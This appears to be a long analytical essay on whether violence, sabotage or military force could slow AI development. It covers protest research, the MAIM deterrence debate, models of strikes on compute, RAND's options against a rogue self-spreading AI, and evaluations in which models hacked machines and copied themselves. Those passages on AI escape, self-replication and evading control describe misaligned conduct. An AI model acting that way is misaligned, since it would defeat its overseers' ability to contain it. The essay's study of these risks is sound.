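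Reading an article is very different from living near an attack, and such experiments cannot show whether officials give in to threats. Real election results point more clearly to a backlash. Commons Library's *Protest Movements* cites research by Wasow on American civil rights protests in the 1960s. Places with nonviolent protests tended to vote more Democratic, as the protesters wanted, while places with more violent protests voted more Republican. Other differences between those places may explain part of the pattern.

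A reader of Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed research on protests was 80 per cent confident that violent protest does not work, but only 40 per cent confident that it backfires. This seems fair, since the evidence that violence rarely works is stronger than the evidence that it makes matters worse. Another reader suspects that academics would be reluctant to publish a paper in favour of violence, which would bias any such review.

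### When machine breaking worked

The best counterexample is the Captain Swing riots in the English countryside. From the summer of 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, which separated grain from straw and took away work that many of them had relied on in winter. They also burned property and demanded higher wages. Landowners and farmers received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented leader. *The violent Captain Swing?* reports that the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 1,475 incidents in 36 counties. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes a count of 3,000 riots over two years.

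In *Captain Swing* (1969), Hobsbawm and Rudé argued that the machines did not return on their former scale after the riots. If so, intimidation reached well beyond the farms that rioters attacked. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth later found some support for this. Their working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas affected by the riots.

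This does not prove that the riots caused the slowdown. The published version, *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), omits the finding from its abstract and focuses on how the machines caused riots. To test that, Caprettini and Voth used the share of heavy soil in each parish, which influenced whether farmers adopted the machines. Their method does not settle whether riots then discouraged adoption. They also found less rioting where workers had other job options. Labour was therefore probably cheap in the areas with the most rioting, and farmers there may have had less reason to buy machines even without the threats.

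If intimidation did work, several conditions helped. Farmers lived among the labourers who threatened them and could not easily move their farms. They could also return to threshing by hand, which cost them little where wages were low. The labourers benefited whenever the machines in their own parish stood idle for a winter, even if farmers elsewhere kept using theirs.

To stop, AI companies would have to give up their main business, and no group of workers could do the same job by hand. The companies can move projects to other states or countries, and they expect enormous profits if they continue. There have also been far fewer attacks than in the riots of 1830. A person who fears extinction gains almost nothing from a pause in one place.

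*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) distinguishes hostility to machines from machine breaking meant to put pressure on employers. An employer could end the second kind of dispute by raising wages, but no AI company could end a campaign against superintelligence with a similar concession, because its competitors would keep developing AI.

The parallel is closer for a single data centre. A frightened councillor might vote against it, and a company might prefer a quieter town. Violence could then succeed locally, but the company would probably build elsewhere, so the world's total compute would stay about the same.

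The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* expects angry people to attack people rather than machines. A loom was easy to smash, but a data centre has fences and guards, and its software has copies elsewhere. The essay cites William Horsfall, a mill owner whom machine breakers killed in 1812. Attackers may choose people because they are easier to reach, even if killing them does nothing to stop the technology.

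### How companies and governments might react

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that attacks on developers would increase the danger from AI. It lists many possible reactions, mostly without evidence, and some are much more plausible than others.

Tighter secrecy is among the most plausible effects of an attack. A company could cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits, hide more of its research and treat internal critics as potential threats. Some protection would be justified, so excessive measures would be hard to challenge. Secrecy would also make any future AI law harder to enforce, because regulators depend on auditors and whistleblowers to learn what companies are doing.

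Violence could also harm lawful critics of AI. Banks and web hosts might refuse to serve campaign groups, and politicians might cancel meetings with them. Yudkowsky says some people already call criticism of AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that will sooner or later prompt someone to commit violence. He replies that leaders of a movement should urge their followers to stay peaceful, as they have done, but cannot be held responsible for what everyone with a mental illness does. If the risk of one such person reacting violently were enough to silence criticism, nobody could discuss any serious danger.

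A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* doubts that violence would discredit the whole movement. He argues that militant environmentalists formed separate groups and had little effect on mainstream climate activism. The historical data give this view limited support at best. Among the 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, a simultaneous armed struggle did not improve a campaign's chances of success, and campaigns with one tended to have fewer participants. But those campaigns opposed governments, and the public may find it easier to distinguish peaceful critics of AI from a lone attacker.

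The prediction that violence would speed up AI is more speculative. The essay suggests that executives who feared for their lives would rush to build superior technology to protect themselves. They might equally become more cautious, and the case for intimidation assumes that fear drives people away. The industry could also become a little slower and less careful at once, if the most worried employees resigned and those who remained were more willing to take risks.

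The essay also warns that China would immediately stop cooperating with any movement associated with violence. This seems overstated, because China would negotiate a treaty with other governments, not with activists. American politicians have more reason to avoid a cause that the public connects with attacks, because they need voters' support.

Yudkowsky also cites his opponents' behaviour as evidence that violence would cause a backlash. Some supporters of faster AI development have taunted critics for not acting violently, and he infers that they expect violence to help their side. Some may expect this, but others may only want to accuse the critics of hypocrisy. Even those who expect violence to help their side could be wrong.

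### The moral objection

People can oppose violence without settling any of these questions. On the moral view, an attacker has no right to kill or terrorise others, even if doing so would delay AI. The victims could include a security guard or an executive's sleeping child, who never agreed to die because of someone else's prediction about AI.

Yudkowsky deliberately relies on the practical argument because he thinks it can persuade people whom a moral argument would not. He compares attacking AI companies to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. Killing puppies will not help, however certain the parent is that the child is dying.

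Some critics who also reject violence think it is unfair to compare violence meant to slow AI to killing a puppy to cure cancer. It is easy to imagine how frightening researchers might slow research, but nobody can explain how killing a puppy would treat cancer. One reader suggests a closer parallel, a man who kills smokers or bombs nuclear power stations because he associates them with cancer. He at least names a possible cause, and an effective reply has to show where his reasoning goes wrong.

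The practical argument also seems incomplete. If the only reason not to attack people is that it fails, someone who finds a plan he thinks will work has no reason to stop. Research on violent movements is too uncertain to rule out success, and a person who expects human extinction may accept even a 7 per cent chance of it. The moral objection to attacking people still applies when the odds are disputed.

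Moral condemnation alone can also fail to persuade. A person who believes that billions will die may think that one death is justified to prevent it, and telling him that violence is never acceptable does not address that reasoning. Most people also make exceptions to that rule for the police and armed forces. But people who believe that a great cause justifies killing have often been wrong about the facts, so a firm rule against it would prevent more harm than case-by-case judgement, which gives even someone who cares only about results a reason to follow it.

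Yudkowsky supports force by states to uphold an international ban. He argues that this differs from individual violence because good laws are predictable, so people can learn the rules and avoid punishment, whereas nobody can reliably avoid an attack by a stranger. A reader objects that governments can be arbitrary too, and that the English Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because it defended established rules that the king had broken. This objection weakens the claim that only states can use force legitimately, but it does little to justify firebombing a house, because the attacker enforces no rule that his victim could have known and obeyed.

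The public's moral judgement also affects whether violence can succeed. In Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, a 2019 survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries found that nonviolent tactics greatly increased support for a movement, mainly because respondents thought the tactics morally right and less because they expected them to work. If people judge critics of AI in the same way, a movement that rejects violence only because it doesn't work may win less trust than one that also calls it wrong.

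## How long could a state delay AI by destroying hardware?

Individuals and small groups have never destroyed enough hardware to slow AI development. A state with missiles and aircraft could destroy far more, but the delay would depend largely on how quickly its rival rebuilt. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) predicted that governments would sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects, and thought this prospect could keep the peace.

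### Deterrence by sabotage

They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, so they have less reason to make one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because the victim could still strike back. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

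*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and replies to critics. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and no rival could rely on a promise not to use them. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A small lead could then grow into an overwhelming one. The developer could also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

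They argue that AI projects are easier to attack than to defend. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a company cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would have to spend time and money that its competitors would spend on research.

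The threat is meant to escalate in steps. A worried government would begin with covert interference or cyberattacks and attack buildings only if its rival carried on. Each step would show that the government was serious and give the rival a chance to stop. Governments would also discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate, and would allow some inspection. They would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that suggested they were preparing to seek dominance. MAIM therefore depends on keeping AI hardware somewhat vulnerable, although the hardware's owners want to protect it.

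### Can a government recognise the danger in time?

Spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can judge algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because the company needed much less money and infrastructure than its American rivals. A government that watched only the hardware could miss a breakthrough. It could also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, wrongly conclude that the rival was close to superintelligence, and attack. If both sides know the other might make this mistake, each has a reason to strike first.

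Even good intelligence work could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that analysts identify 90 per cent of those but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. They would raise about 14 alarms on average, more than nine of them false.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, doubts that states could agree on a usable red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. A red line at fully automated AI research would come so late that a rival might have little time to respond. Companies also automate research gradually, possibly without any single step that looks like a violation. An earlier red line, based on what a model can do, would be hard to apply because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too.

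Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the reasoning circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspectors, but the threat is weak until inspectors can tell whether the rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the American power grid collapsed and only the response would be uncertain. With AI, a government may not know whether the forbidden act has happened.

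They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but deterrence still requires the visibility that is missing.

### Would the threat change a rival's mind?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, because a government that halts its AI programme loses it just as it would if sabotage succeeded. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and thinks sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Carrying on is still worth 20, while giving up is worth nothing. The government will stop only if carrying on does it other harm worth more than 20, or if stopping has its own benefits.

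Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carries on must pay for expensive defences and faces more severe attacks later, while a state that stops under a mutual agreement no longer has to fear its rival's superintelligence. They also argue that the threat would be useful even against a government that could not be deterred, because it might slow the project or steer its developers away from the riskiest methods.

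Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of the parallel between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. One objection is that a state may not know who sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this matters for retaliation but not for MAIM, because the prospect of losing the project discourages a state whoever the saboteur is. But a victim that guesses wrongly might retaliate against an innocent country.

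Sabotage may also be too weak to deter a state from developing advanced AI. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. The exercises are a small sample and reflect what their players and organisers believed. If the results hold in practice, though, a delay alone will not deter a state that expects to dominate the world, or fears that its rival will. The attacker would have to threaten further punishment, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI, and this would make a wider war more likely.

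Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that fear of such a war is a strong reason for China not to attack American data centres. AI hardware is also closely tied to the rest of the economy and to the armed forces, so a strike meant to be limited may look like the start of a general attack. Supporters of MAIM say that gradual escalation gives both sides time to negotiate, but each might keep escalating because it expects the other to back down at the next step.

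Delaney gives rough probabilities for three stages. He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 per cent. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Their product, about 25 per cent, is his estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months.

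By his own definition, however, the six-month delay has happened by the second stage, so its probability should be 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure fits the stronger claim that the United States would give up developing superintelligence alone. Both numbers are one analyst's judgement, and changing the probability at each stage by a few points would alter them considerably.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A government has less reason to attack in a crisis if the attack would delay AI only briefly. But resilience also makes it harder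 to stop a reckless project by force, so its value depends on whether a needless war is a greater danger than a race that can't be stopped.

### A model of military strikes

Much of this debate depends on how long an attack would delay AI. One quantitative model estimates the delay from strikes on US and Chinese compute. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good AI model with half the computation, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

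The model's target is the amount of effective compute at which a milestone such as superintelligence becomes possible. It calculates each country's physical compute at each date from a forecast of chip production and estimates of national shares. China's share of the world total starts at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, because the modeller assumes tighter limits on its access to foreign chips. The estimates of software progress come from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That model links progress to compute because researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research.

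The modeller then removes some of the hardware and calculates how much later each country reaches the target. The strikes come in three scales:

| Scale | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either large data centres, with 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute, or chip production | Very little delay from hitting data centres. Hitting production delays AI nearly ten times as long at best, but only if the attack comes early |
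| Medium | Data centres and chip production together | Not much more delay at best, but later attacks remain effective for longer |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 per cent of the new compute installed each month | The longest delays |

The modeller concludes that even extensive attacks would delay a country by roughly one to five years, not stop it permanently. No scenario gave a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

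An attack on chip production is therefore most effective early on. Most of the chips that will eventually matter do not exist yet, so destroying production removes a great deal of future compute. But an attack is also hardest to justify then, because the evidence that anyone is close to superintelligence is weak. By the time the evidence is strong, the defender has probably installed most of the chips it needs.

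A delay of several years would require attacks on several dozen sites, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power. This would be harder for China than for the United States, because China would have to destroy more sites with armed forces less able to operate far from home. Attacking the production that supplies American companies would also cut off chips that China imports, and a counterstrike could then leave China further behind than before.

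The estimates assume an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. Nobody has observed one, and there has been no past campaign against AI compute to test the model against. The model's finding that small strikes achieve little is easier to check, because part of it follows from simple arithmetic.

### Why the losses wash out

Suppose a country's compute doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 of its 100 units. If the remaining 10 units keep doubling at that rate, the country will have 100 units again after log₂(10) years, or about 3.3 years.

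But chip factories do not make chips in proportion to the number that survive in data centres. Before the attack, the country expected another 100 units over the following year. If these still arrive as planned, the stock is back to 100 units after about 11 months. The delay then shrinks as the 90 lost units become a smaller share of the total. The stock reaches 200 units about six months late, 400 units three and a half months late, and 800 units less than two months late.

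To keep the country 3.3 years behind its plan, the attacker must also destroy 90 per cent of every later delivery, which holds the stock at a tenth of its planned size. These continuing attacks are why the model's maximal strikes work much better than a single attack on data centres. They also amount to a war with no planned end, because the stock starts to catch up as soon as the attacks stop.

Faster growth shortens the recovery. If the country's hardware stock triples every year, as the world's did in 2025, it returns to its old level in about seven months if deliveries continue as planned, or in 2.1 years if growth starts from the surviving stock.

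A government can also concentrate the surviving chips in one project. Suppose the leading developer had 20 of the original 100 units and used half of them for research and the rest to serve customers. If the attack leaves 10 units in the whole country and the government gives that developer nine of them for research only, the project has nine research units, down from ten. If the attack destroyed only half the country's compute, the same 90% share would give the project 45 units, more than four times what it had before.

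The model includes a transfer of this size, which nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. In some of the minimal scenarios, the leading project ends up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. For example, China might blockade Taiwan to deprive American companies of chips, and frighten the American government into a crash programme.

These numbers don't include the drawbacks of concentration. Every other company would lose its chips, and the public would lose many of the services that run on them. The surviving hardware would also be spread over many sites and designed for different uses, so nine scattered units would be less useful for training than nine at one site.

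Better algorithms make up for some of the remaining loss. An attack on data centres does not destroy what researchers know, and any improvement they make afterwards increases the value of each surviving chip. If hardware and software each double effective compute every year, effective compute grows fourfold a year. A country that stays at a tenth of its planned hardware is then log₄(10) years behind, or about 20 months, compared with 3.3 years if only hardware improved. This assumes that software improves as fast as before, even though researchers have far fewer chips for their experiments.

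### Would the defender really keep building?

The model assumes that the defending country carries on with its planned construction regardless of cost. The modeller expects an attack to make private investors and insurers less willing to fund or insure buildings that an enemy has shown it can destroy. If half the planned deliveries were cancelled, the country in the example would need about 18 months instead of 11 to regain its old level.

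A government could pay instead, and would have a strong motive to do so if it believed its survival depended on AI. But it might decide that the project had become too dangerous, or need the money for the war. Construction in the Gulf continued after the 2026 strikes, which is some evidence that investors tolerate danger, but those strikes were not aimed at destroying most of a country's AI compute.

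Even with enough money, recovery could take longer than calculated, because new chips need buildings with power and cooling, and the attack would have destroyed many of these. Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf were still partly out of service months later. An attack on chip production would delay recovery further by reducing the supply of replacements.

Software progress would probably slow too. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a scenario model of agreements to restrain AI, compute doubles every six months and research capacity every twelve. On the simplest reading, research capacity grows with the square root of compute. A country with a tenth of its planned compute would then do research at about a third (√0.1) of the planned speed.

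The next table combines these uncertainties. Hardware and software each double yearly before the attack, which destroys 90 per cent of the hardware. The target is four times the effective compute that the country had just before the attack, a level it would otherwise have reached one year later. The figures show how late it arrives:

| Deliveries after the attack | Software progress at full speed | At a third of full speed | None |
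|---|---|---|---|
| All planned chips arrive | 4 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| One-tenth of planned chips arrive | 20 months | 3 years | 4.3 years |

The same initial attack delays AI by anywhere from four months to more than four years. The right-hand figures in the top row are probably too high, because software research would speed up again as new chips arrived. In the bottom row, the middle figure seems the most reasonable, since researchers would still have some chips and could use them to improve algorithms.

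These calculations treat every month of delay as equally useful, but a month gained by bombing may be less useful than one gained by agreement. The defender would have good reason to move its projects into secret, fortified sites under military control and to concentrate on AI that could defeat the attacker. Its researchers might have more time but less freedom to work on safety, and foreign experts would be less able to check their work.

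### A treaty with force behind it

States could instead agree to limit AI and use force only against those that broke the agreement. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI recounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with a similar aim. Such a treaty could require owners to move their AI chips to a limited number of registered sites, where inspectors would check how the chips were used.

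Gathering the chips beforehand would make force more effective. Inspectors would already know where most of the hardware was. Enforcers could also cut off a violator's chips without bombing anything, as long as they still controlled the site. Above all, a limit on new chips would stop the deliveries that let a country recover.

Suppose 95 per cent of a country's compute is in registered sites when it expels the inspectors, and the other treaty members destroy those sites. If the treaty has stopped chip production, the violator is left with 5 per cent and cannot replace the rest until it has rebuilt a factory. Without a treaty, losing the same 95 per cent would delay a country by less than a year if its compute was doubling annually and its planned deliveries still arrived. The treaty's advantage comes as much from controlling production as from knowing the targets. That advantage would be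 smaller if the violator had hidden many chips beforehand.

MIRI favours red lines based on advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centres, because outsiders can monitor these more easily than a model's abilities. However, such limits would also delay some beneficial AI.

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, also uses the threat of destruction but lets the number of chips keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a deal in which the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If one side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres, under a policy called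 Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

The growing stock of chips makes a breach more dangerous every year. As Forethought reads the plan, compute increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year without the extra chips would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If enforcers needed several days to detect cheating and decide what to do, they could be too late.

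States might also decide not to act. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. Forethought calculates that by 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States under the plan. After mutual destruction, both would have to use chips they had kept in storage, and China would have only a tenth as much compute as the United States. Carrying out the threat would therefore weaken China's position in any race that followed. To prevent a quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then might be most of the physical economy.

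As one possible fix, Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more believable and the response faster, but one false alarm could then destroy much of two economies before anyone checked it.

Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. A cheat would then have fewer chips to exploit, and governments could add more later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The drawback is that secret projects can steal software more easily than they can obtain hardware. Larger models that reason in readable text may also be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot read.

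At the growth rates in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a one-year pause that allowed chips to accumulate would end with four times as much compute and about twice the research capacity. Part of the year gained would be lost once development resumed.

Any plan to enforce a treaty by bombing faces the objection that the target may belong to a nuclear power. A treaty can make an attack lawful among its members and give a violator clear warning, but a country that has refused to sign, or has left, may still treat the attack as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotaging AI projects to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, both have them. The threat of force is therefore more credible against countries with little hardware than against the two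 whose compliance matters most.

Whether an attack is ever worth the risk of nuclear war depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and strict supervision reduces that to about 40 per cent. Someone who accepted those figures, and thought nuclear war equally bad, could in principle accept up to a 35 per cent chance of nuclear war to secure that supervision. Someone who thought supervision would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent could accept no more than a 5 per cent chance. Both limits assume that the attack would bring about effective supervision. If it brought only a short delay followed by a more secretive race, even a small chance of nuclear war would be hard to justify.

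## Could force stop an AI that had already spread?

An AI that had copied itself around the world would be harder to target than a rival state's data centres, because it would run on machines belonging to many companies, universities and governments, some of which might not know it was there. In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer examines what the United States could do about such an AI. He told Vox that people propose "wild options" for these scenarios without considering whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

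### Why the paper leaves out conventional strikes

Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread worldwide and that the authorities expect it to cause a catastrophe soon for humanity and the American government. He leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, as well as local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres.

In a footnote, he dismisses conventional strikes on power and computing infrastructure because he concluded, after a "cursory examination", that they would be difficult to extend to the whole world. He lists strikes on key infrastructure as a subject for future research. The paper gives a reason to doubt that strikes would work but doesn't show that they would fail.

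His doubt seems justified, since even the loss of all 86 sites in Epoch AI's database would leave more than half of the world's AI compute. The remaining compute is in smaller sites, many of them in countries that would regard a strike as an act of war.

### A pulse from space

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. It causes voltage surges in wires, which can disrupt or destroy the electronics connected to them. One explosion affects a huge area, so the attacker wouldn't need to know which machines the AI is using. Vermeer argues that using a HEMP against an AI makes sense only if four assumptions hold.

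The pulse would have to damage enough of the AI's hardware to stop it. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and concrete and masonry also give useful protection. Large data centres may be built of such materials. Many modern devices have some protection against static electricity, which also helps against a pulse. Vermeer thinks the real effect is probably unknowable unless somebody sets off a weapon. The pulse might do more harm to the power grid than to the chips, which would cut off electricity to people as well as to the AI.

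The attacker would also need enough weapons. Vermeer assumes for illustration that each explosion produces a strong pulse over 100,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take 150 explosions. Fewer would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough or if less land had to be covered. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, which would give other governments a chance to react before the last one.

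A government could use far fewer weapons if it knew which sites to target, but Vermeer points out that cutting the power to those sites would then be a better option. HEMP is better than simpler methods only when the AI's location is unknown, which is also when it requires the most weapons.

His third assumption is that the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to fight back. People would lose electricity, communications and computers, which they might need to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack might leave it in a stronger position.

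Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. They would see American warheads approaching and their own infrastructure failing, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. A warning might help, but they would have to believe it within minutes or hours. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold.

Even a fairly successful attack might leave many copies of the AI running. With the chip numbers from the earlier example (20 million in the world, 1 per cent of the working ones obtainable, 64 per copy), the AI could run about 3,100 copies before the attack. If the pulses reached 90 per cent of the chips and destroyed half of those, it could still run about 1,700. Blackouts might stop most of these for a while, but the owners of the surviving data centres would try to restore power for their own reasons, and might restart the AI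 without knowing it.

### Cutting off the internet

Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from making more copies and keep existing copies from working together. Vermeer considers doing this by interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, and by physically disconnecting cables and exchanges.

The main obstacle is the internet's redundancy. It has no central switch, and its networks route traffic independently. Vermeer thinks most of the largest networks are probably based outside the United States, so the US government would need control over many foreign companies at once. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, over 1,000 exchanges where networks meet, and many satellite and private links. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect them all quickly enough to matter. Software interference could have a wider effect, but a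 very capable AI might find other routes or manage without services designed for human convenience.

A partial shutdown could still slow the AI down. If the available speed fell from 10 gigabits a second to 10 megabits, sending a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days instead of 13 minutes. Short messages would still get through almost instantly, so the disruption would hinder copying much more than coordination between existing copies.

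Shutting down the internet would also disrupt services people depend on, including banks, emergency services, traffic control, the armed forces and the control systems for power and water. Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which services failed and for how long. A country that had prepared offline alternatives could tolerate a longer shutdown.

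Even a perfect internet shutdown would only contain the AI, because a copy whose weights are stored on the machine that runs it can keep working offline. People would still have to find and remove each copy, and organise the search without the internet.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with more specialised AI. He describes two types, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

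Both would have to spread to other people's computers and adapt when the rogue AI resisted, so each could become a second AI out of control. Designers could give the vermin an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first. If the hunter's makers restrict it enough to keep control, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, and Vermeer thinks it might be impossible to make a hunter that is both effective and controllable.

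The defenders would have a large advantage, because they could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power in small amounts from many places. That advantage is a reason to be careful with force. Destroying half the world's chips at random would take about half from each side and leave the balance the same, but an attack that mostly hit large data centres could favour the rogue AI, because the defenders' chips are more concentrated.

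Vermeer considers these tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two options. He suggests that a government could use them first, then restrict the internet to limit further spread, and keep HEMP as a last resort. The order matters because the tools can't reach infected machines over a network that the government has already shut down, and a pulse could disable the data centres they run on.

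### Who is attacking?

All three options assume that the government already knows it is fighting a rogue AI. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, the participants did not know this at the start. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different group each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator led the discussion as the National Security Advisor.

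In the first half, they learned of a cyberattack that had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then investigators had found that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were behind the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun to take control of factories, but they did not communicate and nobody knew their motives.

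In every exercise, the participants wanted to identify the attacker before choosing a response, because the best responses conflicted. If China had done it, they would treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to prevent further Chinese action, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. It would be very hard to mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time.

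If officials thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China was responsible and a 40 per cent chance that a rogue AI was, acting against China would carry a 40 per cent chance of confronting the country whose help they needed. The participants therefore looked for what they called "no-regret" options, which would be sensible whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyberdefences, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

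Once participants in all four exercises knew the attacker was an AI, they wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively after the AI had spread so far. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed to organise any response.

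Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and participants disagreed about whether civilians might help by destroying machines that the AI could use. Some objected that vigilantes could destroy systems needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. This objection seems stronger than the case for civilian help, because a civilian would have even more trouble than the government telling which machines the AI controlled.

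The exercises show how some informed people reason about such a crisis, but they are not evidence that one is likely. The designers decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide within a week, and participants had no chance to stop them earlier.

### Can AI systems spread by themselves?

To spread in this way, an AI would have to obtain its own weights, find suitable computers, install itself there and avoid removal. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested AI models on simplified versions of these tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

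High scores on separate tasks don't mean a model can complete the whole sequence. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. AISI also found that the models were better at early stages, such as obtaining money and compute, than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. It thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. AISI designed the tests mainly to identify models that probably can't replicate themselves because they fail some of the tasks. A model that passes them all might still be unable to do so.

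Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, tested the whole sequence a few months later. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI models to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. One small open-weight model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied itself in 33 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but these two had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

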